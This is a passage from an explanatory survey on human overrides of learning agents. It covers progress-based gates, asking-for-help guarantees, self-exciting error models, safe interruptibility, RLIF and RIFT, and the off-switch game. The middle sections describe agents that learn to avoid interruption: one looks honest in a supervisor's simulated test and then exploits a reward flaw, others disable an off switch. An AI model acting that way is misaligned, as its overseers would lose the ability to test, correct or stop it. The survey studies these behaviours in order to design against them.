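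*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) bases its gate on the robot's progress. A general-purpose model estimates how much of the task the robot has completed from the camera images and the written instruction. The gate calls a person if this estimate drops sharply over a short window, for example because the robot dropped an object, or if it stops rising over a longer one. The gate does not depend on how the policy works, so it needs no recalibration when the policy changes.

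The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that trigger the gate and the share of successful runs that do not. With settings selected for each of four simulated tasks, the gate scored at least 0.96 on all four, higher than *ThriftyDAgger* and four other monitors. Settings chosen on some tasks also worked on others. But the gate reacts too late to prevent a sudden collision, as does an operator who waits for a stall.

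Novelty, risk and progress describe how the robot is doing alone, which is only half of the intervention advantage. For robots that explore an area, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) predicts both the outcome if the robot continues alone and the outcome if a person helps, which may depend on that person's expertise. The robot learns from existing data, with a penalty that lowers the estimated value of choices the data rarely contain. This penalty is a sensible precaution, but it can bring back the censoring problem by making continuing alone look worse in states where the robots in the dataset seldom did so.

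### A guarantee for agents that ask for help

Novelty gates rely on the idea that an agent can act safely in situations similar to those it knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove conditions under which this works. Their agent makes T decisions. In each situation x, it either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, where catastrophe means irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe across all T decisions is the product of the payoffs, so small risks accumulate. Repeating a 99.9% safe action 1,000 times leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

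Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

R = Π μ(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ(x_t, agent's action)

The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new situation, it relies on *local generalisation*. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation x′, the chance of safety changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.05 and the distance is 0.1, the change is at most 0.005.

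This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a vanishing share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their example divides the situations the agent could face into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another.

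Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no answer, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of its decisions there, or about 450,000 times. A wrong guess has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The guarantee therefore also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, d. With two actions, d is the size of the largest set of situations for which every possible combination of actions is produced by some policy in the class. This version of the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a small region. A parameter σ measures how evenly they are spread and equals 1 for a uniform distribution.

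The agent follows three steps for each decision:

1. Pick a candidate policy from the class, favouring those that agreed with the mentor's earlier answers.
2. With a small probability, ask the mentor regardless of the situation, and use the answer to update the weights of the candidates.
3. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that the candidate now proposes. If it is too far away, ask the mentor, and if it is close enough, take the action.

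The random questions in the second step are a form of experimentation. They reveal the mentor's choice even in situations the agent would have handled alone, so the agent's record also includes cases that did not look difficult.

Suppose that n numbers describe a situation and that D is the largest distance between any two situations that occur. For two possible actions, the bounds are

expected regret ≤ constant · (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

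expected questions ≤ constant · T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ)

As T grows, both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks a question approach zero. The regret result is stronger than the usual regret bound because it limits the extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run, not just the average per decision.

However, the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help can fall extremely slowly. If one number describes each situation, the main factor in that share is T^(−1/6), where T is the number of decisions, which gives 10% for a million decisions. With ten numbers it is T^(−1/42), or 72%, and a robot's camera image contains thousands of numbers. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but not that a realistic agent would need little help.

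*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent must also earn a reward. Regret is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state and the agent's total reward. An agent that enters a dead end therefore accumulates regret at every later step, even if it does as well as possible from there.

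The proof divides regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. If the earlier type of guarantee limits the total excess risk to R and rewards lie between 0 and 1, worse states add at most T · R to regret, because each of the T steps loses at most R on average, and worse actions add at most R. Since R approaches zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step. For a million decisions, the main factor in the share of questions is 3% with one number per situation and 53% with ten.

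The new result still requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, observe the full state and know the class of policies. Both theorems also depend on the quality of the mentor. Regret measures only the gap between mentor and agent, so the mentor may make mistakes, but then a small regret does not imply safety. A mentor who is safe on 99.99% of decisions has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making 100,000 decisions without a catastrophe, and an agent could match that mentor and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole run. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment fell far short of that standard.

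### Errors that come in clusters

An agent's reliability can depend on its past errors as well as on familiarity. A coding agent that has just misread a test result may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again. An agent that hadn't made the first error might handle the same file well. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this by letting the error rate depend on past errors.

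They distinguish *state incidents*, in which the agent gets a fact about the project wrong, from *action incidents*, in which it attempts something invalid. In one recorded session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, but it had already inspected code that contained the step.

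In their simulation, the rate of incidents of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + (1 − e) · Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)

The baseline μᵢ is the rate without any recent errors. The sum runs over all past incidents, each of type j and at time s. The function φᵢⱼ gives how much an incident of type j raises the later rate of type i, and it shrinks with time. This is a self-exciting, or *Hawkes*, process. The checking effort e is between 0 and 1.

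For example, suppose the baseline is 0.35 incidents per hour and one incident initially adds 0.5 per hour. The rate rises to 0.85 without checking, but only to 0.40 with a checking effort of 0.9. Checking never reduces the baseline, so even perfect checking leaves some incidents.

The model has two regimes. When the human directs the work, they choose what to do next and how carefully to check the AI's contributions. When the agent works alone, actions follow a fixed policy, and an automatic safeguard checks with an effort of only 0.01. State incidents directly reduce the quality of the project, while action incidents temporarily make the agent's later recommendations worse.

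The supervisor chooses a switching rate, ν, rather than the exact moment to switch regimes. The chance of a switch within time h is 1 − exp(−νh), and the average wait is 1/ν. The highest rate in the simulation is 4, so the average wait for a takeover is at least a quarter of a time unit. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which the model leaves out.

With the simulation's costs, the supervisor tries to

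maximise E[ g(X_T) + ∫ ( f(X_t) − C_t − 0.15ν_t² ) dt − 25 · [X]_T − 0.2 · J ]

X is the quality of the project, g rewards the final quality, and f rewards quality along the way. C is the running cost, which includes checking. The term in ν² penalises high switching rates, and each of the J switches carries a penalty of 0.2. [X]_T sums the squares of the small changes in quality, so it penalises an erratic project even if its final quality is high.

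If the supervisor knew the expected value of being in each regime, the best switching rate would be

ν = (value of the other regime − value of the current regime − 0.2) / 0.3

kept between 0 and 4. This is another rule with two thresholds, except that a larger advantage also leads to a faster switch. With an advantage of 0.5, the rate is 1.

### Evidence from agent logs

Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors help predict later ones. They fitted models to 85 coding-agent sessions from AgentLogs and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. They compared each Hawkes model with a model that used the same background information but no history of incidents, and scored both by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns a higher probability to what happened.

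| Data and prediction | Gain from incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, timing of incidents | 10.0 | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs, timing and type | 15.3 | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench, failures per 1,000 decisions | 4.2 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

The timing gain on AgentLogs is modest, equivalent to multiplying the likelihood by about 1.2 for each incident. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs in which agents work under conflicting goals and rules. The researchers predicted 270 technical failures in those runs, such as calling a tool without a required argument.

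The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the AgentLogs result in particular could change with more data. Only 23 of the 52 test incidents followed an earlier incident in the same session. On a smaller test set they had used before, the 95% interval for the timing gain ran from −2.1 to 6.5.

Even a reliable prediction would not show that one error causes the next. Errors may cluster because some tasks are hard, the same problem that Shi and Assunção found with failure alarms. The ODCV-Bench comparison accounts for differences between scenarios, but the AgentLogs comparison has no direct measure of how hard each task is. Correcting an error can prevent later errors that it would have caused, but not those that come from the task's difficulty.

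### When the simulated human takes over

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a supervisor in simulation. The supervisor keeps 40 running counts of past incidents, and these counts decay at different rates. The table shows the average value of the objective (higher is better).

| Supervision | Agent starts in control | Human starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent throughout | −98.1 | – |
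| Human throughout | – | −96.0 |
| Adaptive, without memory of when incidents happened | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Adaptive, with that memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Memory helped the adaptive supervisor most when the human started in control. Without it, the supervisor did worse than a human who never handed over control. But the same memory did not improve the results of two other learning algorithms, and the comparison used one trained policy per method.

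The share of time under human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors:

| Strength of excitation | Human time, agent starts | Human time, human starts | Incidents per run, agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0.9% | 5.3% | 5.59 |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% | 5.40 |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 73.6% | 98.1% | 5.13 |

Stronger excitation led to slightly fewer incidents because the human took over more often. The cost of human control had a similarly large effect. Raising its fixed part from 75% to 125% of the baseline cut human time from 76.0% to 13.7% when the agent started in control. A company that misjudged the excitation by a factor of two could therefore assign far too much supervision or almost none. The logs do not contain the values used in the simulation.

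The most important assumption is that checking lowers the rate of later errors. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which outside feedback helped language models repair code, but they did not measure the effect of checking in either dataset. If errors clustered only because some tasks were hard, checking would not lower the later error rate. A takeover might still be worthwhile if the human was better at hard tasks, but the right time to hand back control would be when the hard part was finished.

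In the models, the supervisor also sees every incident as soon as it happens. In AgentLogs, reviewers identified incidents afterwards, sometimes from evidence that appeared later in the session. Delay could matter a great deal, because even in the slowest-fading memory used for these logs, only about 4% of an incident's influence remains after ten minutes. If that speed is realistic, a supervisor who takes ten minutes to notice an error arrives after most of the extra risk has passed, when the error may already have caused others.

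The handback rule also assumes that the influence of old incidents fades with time. The estimated risk therefore falls after a takeover without any evidence that the agent has improved, since the supervisor sees the agent's recommendations only while the agent is in control. The falling estimate prevents the permanent takeover in the warehouse example, but it would also return control to an agent that still held a false belief. Before handing back control, a supervisor could ask the agent for its next action and check whether the earlier error still affects that choice.

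## What happens when the agent learns from being overridden

Most of the models so far treat the agent's policy as fixed, however often the operator overrides it. If the agent is still learning, each override enters its training data and can change how it behaves when nobody intervenes. It may learn to do the task better, but it may also learn to avoid the operator.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) illustrate the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip. These interruptions make going outside less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay inside and sort boxes, even though the person intervened only to keep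 it dry.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

This is the earlier mixture formula with the gate g = θ · I. The function I(s) signals an interruption, for example because the operator has pressed a button, and π_INT is the policy that the interruption imposes, such as stopping all motion. The probability that the signal takes effect is θ, which starts below 1 and rises towards 1 over time. It has to start below 1 because an agent that is always overridden in some state never tries other actions there. The same censoring problem makes a takeover permanent when the operator distrusts a good robot.

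A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every I and every π_INT, there is a suitable schedule for θ under which

V*(s) − V(s) → 0

in the states that the interrupted agent visits. V* is the value of the best policy and V is the value of the agent's own policy, and both assume that no more interruptions will happen. The agent therefore ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

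A small example shows how an agent can fail this test. In the first of two states, action b earns 0.9 and the agent stays where it is, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to choose b, which earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 without interruptions, and always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of always choosing a is at most

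1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5²/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore choose b and never enter the state where the operator could interrupt it, whereas a safely interruptible agent keeps choosing a.

Which of these happens depends on how the agent updates its estimates. After each step, *Q-learning* moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

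where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state, s′. *Sarsa*, another standard method, moves its estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that takes effect next. Q-learning assumes that the agent will be free to make the best choice in the next state, so interruptions there do not affect the estimate. In the example, it values a at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Sarsa includes the forced action and its reward of 0, so it learns to prefer b. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has imposed a different action. They prove that Q-learning and the corrected version, Safe Sarsa, are both safely interruptible.

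Because of this indifference, the safely interruptible agent in the example earns at most 1.75 instead of 1.8. The robot also keeps walking out into the rain, so the operator has to keep interrupting it. Safe interruptibility protects the operator's ability to intervene but does not reduce the operator's work.

The guarantee also requires some interruptions to fail. One schedule that satisfies the theorem sets θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state. If the operator presses the button on every visit, the button works 99% of the time by the 10,000th visit, but by then it has failed about 200 times. A designer can choose a schedule with fewer failures, but the agent then learns more slowly. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents, where a stop button matters most. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker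 result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments. With their schedule for that agent, interruptions still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several agents that learn at once. The definition of safe interruptibility fits scheduled interruptions less well. If the operator shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to do that.

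### Which agents learn to avoid overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to other learning rules and other kinds of override. They add one function to a Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a takes effect in state s, if the agent's policy is π

The result is a *modified-action* Markov decision process. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act. It can also describe damage, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out commands reliably.

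Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can learn to avoid overrides. It can steer towards states where overrides restrict it less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it can change its policy so it does not trigger the override, for example by looking harmless in the supervisor's simulation. The learning rule determines which of these can happen.

| Learning rule | What it uses to value an action | Later overrides | Override of the present action |
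|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Ignored | Ignored |
| Virtual Sarsa (the same idea as Safe Sarsa) | A next action drawn from the agent's policy | Ignored | Ignored |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that takes effect | Taken into account | Ignored |
| Evolution strategies | Only the total reward of whole runs | Taken into account | Taken into account |

None of these agents needs to know that a supervisor exists. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's causal diagram to show that each decision depends on the state and that the agent does not observe the modification. The override rule affects the policy only through training.

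Langlois and Everitt tested the four rules in a small environment whose reward function has a flaw the agent can exploit. The agent first chooses between a simulated and a real version of a task, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The last column follows from this setup, without discounting.

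| Agent | Task it chooses | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

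Each rule consistently led to one behaviour across all 100 training runs. The agent with the highest reward behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw afterwards. Selecting policies by total reward was enough to produce this behaviour, without the agent reasoning about the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so finds out that the reward function is wrong.

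Ignoring modifications is not always desirable, though. In a second environment, the agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore modifications whether they come from an override or from the whisky, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which take modifications into account, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

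A designer can sometimes separate the two cases by choosing which action to record. If the training data for the whisky contain the action the agent chose rather than the random one that replaced it, the loss of control looks like a consequence of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. This works only if the modification depends on the agent's behaviour in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

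### Resuming after a temporary override

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method that adjusts a policy directly can be safely interruptible. Many current agents use such methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. An override creates a problem because the agent may get credit for an action that never took effect.

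In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) address this using a simulated drone that has to reach a destination without hitting other aircraft. They combine the modified-action model with Orseau and Armstrong's formula, set θ to 1, and add a function that gives the probability that control returns to the agent after a given number of steps. During an override, the drone's policy keeps proposing actions. The training method multiplies the credit for each proposal by 1 if the agent had control and by 0 if it did not.

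This does not make the agent indifferent to overrides, because the rewards it receives during an override still affect how it values the actions that came before, much as in Empirical Sarsa. But the overrides in training began at random times whatever the drone did, so it had little opportunity to learn to avoid them. If a pilot overrode the drone in response to dangerous manoeuvres, the incentive to avoid overrides could return.

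Conrad and colleagues mainly studied what happens after an override ends and the drone's policy regains control. The drone's sensors often lose track of other aircraft, so its policy relies on memory, and during an override that memory fills with the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose. They flew each simulated mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. With a standard policy, 23% of the pairs had a failure only in the flight with the override. This fell to between 7% and 14%, depending on the design, when the policy also received its own last proposed action and a signal for whether an override had replaced it. Clearing the drone's memory when the policy regained control made collisions more frequent.

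Long overrides did the most harm. In one test of the standard policy, four overrides of five steps each caused about 30% of missions that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, while a single override of 20 steps caused 48% to fail. A charge per step or per handover would not account for this harm. The figures do not show that overrides are harmful on balance, because the researchers scheduled the overrides in advance instead of using them where the drone needed help. A test with one human operator and 40 flights per design pointed in the same direction, with such failures falling from about 65% to between 21% and 25%.

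### Using overrides as the reward

These methods try to keep overrides from distorting an existing reward function. In robotics, there is often no such function, because success at a task like folding a towel is hard to express as a formula. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the overrides themselves as the reward. The step just before an intervention gets −1 and every other step gets 0. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then looks for a policy with as few interventions as possible. Training therefore creates the incentive that safe interruptibility removes, which is to avoid interventions.

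The idea is that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, whereas a car that learns to avoid interventions should stay out of such situations. The penalty for an intervention resembles the one Saunders and colleagues gave their unblocked agent, except that here the operator can also take over.

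This works only if the timing of interventions contains information about the task. Luo and colleagues assume that the operator intervenes with probability β if

Q_ref(s, operator's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref represents the operator's judgement of how good actions are, which may be better than the operator's own driving. In the experiments, β was typically 0.95. The margin δ is how much worse the agent's action has to be before the operator reacts.

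Let V_ref be the return of the policy behind the operator's judgement and V_op the return of the operator's own driving. The theorem states that the learned policy earns at least

max(V_ref, V_op) − δε/(1 − γ)

where ε limits how often the learned policy departs from those two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger, a method that imitates the operator's corrections, has V_op in place of the maximum. Suppose V_ref = 9, V_op = 7.5, δ = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The last term is then 1, so the guaranteed return is 8 for RLIF and 6.5 for DAgger.

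The proof requires a stricter operator than the formula describes, because it compares the agent's action with the reference policy's action as well as the operator's. It also assumes that the operator's own driving would not meet the conditions for an intervention. Together, these assumptions mean that V_op can be at most δ/(1 − γ) (2 in the example) below V_ref. The guarantee is therefore least useful for operators who judge well but drive very badly, and RLIF's largest lead in the experiments came with such operators.

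The table gives the results with the least skilled simulated operator for each task. The pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen, is measured by success rate. The two walking and hopping tasks are scored on a scale where 100 matches a strong reference policy.

| Task | Operator's own level | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
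| Walker | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The gap between the two RLIF columns is good evidence that the timing of interventions helped the agent to learn. The agents also started with 10 to 50 recorded expert runs, so the timing was not their only source of information. The quality of the operator's judgement mattered too. For the walker, replacing the accurate Q_ref with one based on a very poor policy reduced the score from 103 to 34.

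Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

### Dividing the blame and rewarding the correction

RLIF puts the whole penalty on the last step before the intervention, but people react late and tend to wait until progress has stalled. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, spreads the penalty over several earlier steps:

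new reward = r − λρⁱ

where i counts back from the last step before the intervention, starting at 0. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the last three steps lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The method adds these penalties to a reward for completing the task and limits their total, so that avoiding interventions does not become more important than succeeding.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a bonus for the steps that the human controls. The corrections they recorded were often poor, so the bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions without forcing it to copy them. However, the robot could learn to provoke interventions, because ordinary reinforcement learning passes rewards back to earlier steps and would also reward the mistake that caused the intervention.

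To prevent this, they train two value estimates:

task estimate → r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic estimate → r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The robot chooses actions with the optimistic estimate, but both estimates use the task estimate to value everything after the next step. The bonus therefore raises the value of the correction but not the mistake before it. The bonus has less influence as interventions become rarer. The method's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

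### Why avoiding interventions is not enough

A robot can also avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* shows when this can happen. The argument uses the *occupancy measure*, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

If φ(s, a) is the probability of an intervention, the intervention rate is

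Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The intervention rate is linear in d, so if one policy's occupancy measure is halfway between those of two others, its intervention rate is halfway too. When the agent may use any policy, including random ones, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a face, which can be a corner, an edge or something larger, so the occupancy measures of the policies with the fewest interventions form a face.

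Suppose every aisle in the warehouse is crowded. The robot can cross at normal speed, which is worth 4 as before, cross slowly, which is worth 8, or stop, which is worth 0. The occupancy measure is the share of aisles where the robot takes each action, and the polytope is a triangle with one corner per action. If the operator intervenes only when the robot crosses at normal speed, the policies without interventions form the edge between "always cross slowly" and "always stop". Judged by the number of interventions, all of these policies are perfect, but their returns range from 0 to 8 per aisle.

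The paper defines the *informativeness* of an operator's interventions by the largest difference in true return between two policies on the face. A small difference means the interventions are informative. If the operator intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best policy, the face shrinks to a single point and the robot solves the task by avoiding interventions.

However, a narrow face may contain no good policy. If an overcautious operator blocks every crossing, the only policy left is "always stop". The range is then zero, so the interventions count as perfectly informative, even though the robot never crosses an aisle. The measure is useful only if the operator would accept a good policy.

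The researchers demonstrated the problem in Lunar Lander, using a simulated supervisor that stopped the craft if it descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, and it never landed because its reward gave it no reason to. The paper proves that, when an intervention-free policy exists and the weight on randomness is very small, RLIF amounts to choosing the most random behaviour that avoids interventions.

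### Staying close to an earlier policy

The proposed remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, for example because it has learned from demonstrations. It then maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in the current state are from the prior's, and is zero if they are the same. Because the weight ω is small, RIFT uses this term to choose among the policies that avoid interventions, favouring those whose actions were likely under the prior.

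In the warehouse, with ω close to zero, RIFT removes the action that triggers interventions and keeps the others in the same proportions. If the prior crosses slowly in 45% of aisles and stops in 10%, the new policy crosses slowly in 45/55, or 82%, of aisles. RLIF would split its choices equally between crossing slowly and stopping. The table shows two priors, with returns measured without the operator.

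| Policy | Crosses slowly | Crosses at normal speed | Stops | Intervention rate | Return per aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prior | 45% | 45% | 10% | 45% | 5.4 |
| RIFT from the good prior | 82% | 0 | 18% | 0 | 6.5 |
| Timid prior | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 2.6 |
| RIFT from the timid prior | 18% | 0 | 82% | 0 | 1.5 |
| RLIF | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 4.0 |

The paper proves that RIFT improves on its prior, but the improvement is in the intervention rate. Let N be the intervention rate and Ψ the penalty for departing from the prior. Since the new policy has the lowest total,

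N(new) + ω · Ψ(new) ≤ N(prior) + ω · Ψ(prior)

The prior has the lowest possible Ψ, so N(new) cannot be higher than N(prior). N(new) is strictly lower unless the prior already had the fewest possible interventions. The proof does not use the task's true reward, so fewer interventions do not guarantee a higher return. The timid robot's interventions disappear, for example, while its return falls from 2.6 to 1.5. Another result in the paper shows that no method can avoid this in general, because if the face contains more than one occupancy measure, any way of choosing among them is suboptimal under some reward function.

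In the experiments, the priors were good enough for RIFT to work well. The table gives success rates in Lunar Lander, where the simulated supervisor judged actions by their value.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes on time | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for an intervention | 20% | 95% |
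| Raises a false alarm in 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Raises a false alarm in 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed interventions did less harm to RIFT than false alarms, because a false alarm ends the run and the agent never sees what would have come next. RIFT also did better than RLIF on two simulated running and walking tasks, especially when the prior was good and the interventions were uninformative. When the prior had learned only from the intervention signal, RIFT barely changed the prior's success rate of almost 50%. This supports the researchers' explanation that the prior has to contribute information about the task. All the supervisors were programs, so the results do not show how well RIFT would learn from people.

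How the training data represent a stop mattered as much as the penalty. If the algorithm treats a stop as the end of the task, its target for the last step is −1. If it treats the stop as a break in the recording, the target is −1 + γV(s′), which includes the value of carrying on. In one test, the researchers removed the penalty but recorded stops as the end of the task. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because a stop meant losing all later rewards. As with the robot in the rain, the operator's action had become part of the task.

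### Intervention rate as a measure of progress

Interventions can become rarer without the agent getting better at its task, although developers often take a falling intervention rate as a sign of improvement. In Lunar Lander, interventions became rarer under RLIF while the agent learned not to land. In the pen task, Luo and colleagues found that interventions became rarer as the success rate rose, but their simulated operator compared the values of actions in every state, so the agent had few ways to avoid interventions except by acting well.

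A falling intervention rate is evidence of progress only if the interventions were informative, the operator would have accepted a good policy, and the operator keeps applying the same standard. A tired or overly trusting operator intervenes less even if the agent has not changed. Real operators tend to step in when progress stalls, which helps because a robot that avoids trouble by doing nothing would also trigger interventions.

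A more direct check is to measure task performance. RIFT measures each trained policy's success in runs without the supervisor and its intervention rate in runs with the supervisor. On a real robot, the operator may have to stay for safety, but can still record whether each run completed the task and whether it needed help.

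## When the agent chooses whether to ask

Safe interruptibility makes an agent indifferent to overrides, but an agent can also have a reason to want them, because the operator may know something that it does not. Researchers study this case with game theory. In the earlier models where asking for help carried a penalty, the helper's response was fixed. Here the operator also chooses a response, and the best one depends on what the operator learns from the agent's question.

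### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse an agent that is about to take an action and has an off switch that the operator can press. The action is worth U to the operator. The operator knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent wants what the operator wants, and it has three options:

- It can act without asking, for example by disabling the switch. This is worth E[U].
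- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the operator decide.

If the operator allows exactly the actions with positive U, proposing is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same holds for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is therefore at least as good as either of the other two options, and it is strictly better than both if U could be either positive or negative.

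Suppose the warehouse operator can see whether a crossing will succeed. In a crowded aisle, U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Crossing without asking is worth 4, and asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the operator stops every crossing that would end in a collision. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the operator prevents, 0.2 × 20. In a clear aisle, where the robot succeeds 99% of the time, the difference is only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so any cost of asking above 0.2 would outweigh it.

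The argument requires the operator's decision to depend on U. If the operator allowed every action with the same probability p, asking would be worth pE[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so the agent could do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

### Operators who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model an operator who makes more mistakes when less is at stake:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

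An operator with β close to 0 is almost always right, and one with a very large β is right about half the time. The table applies this formula to the crowded aisle. The last column subtracts a cost of 2 for asking.

| β | Good crossings blocked | Bad crossings allowed | Margin for asking | Margin after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 27% | 12% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
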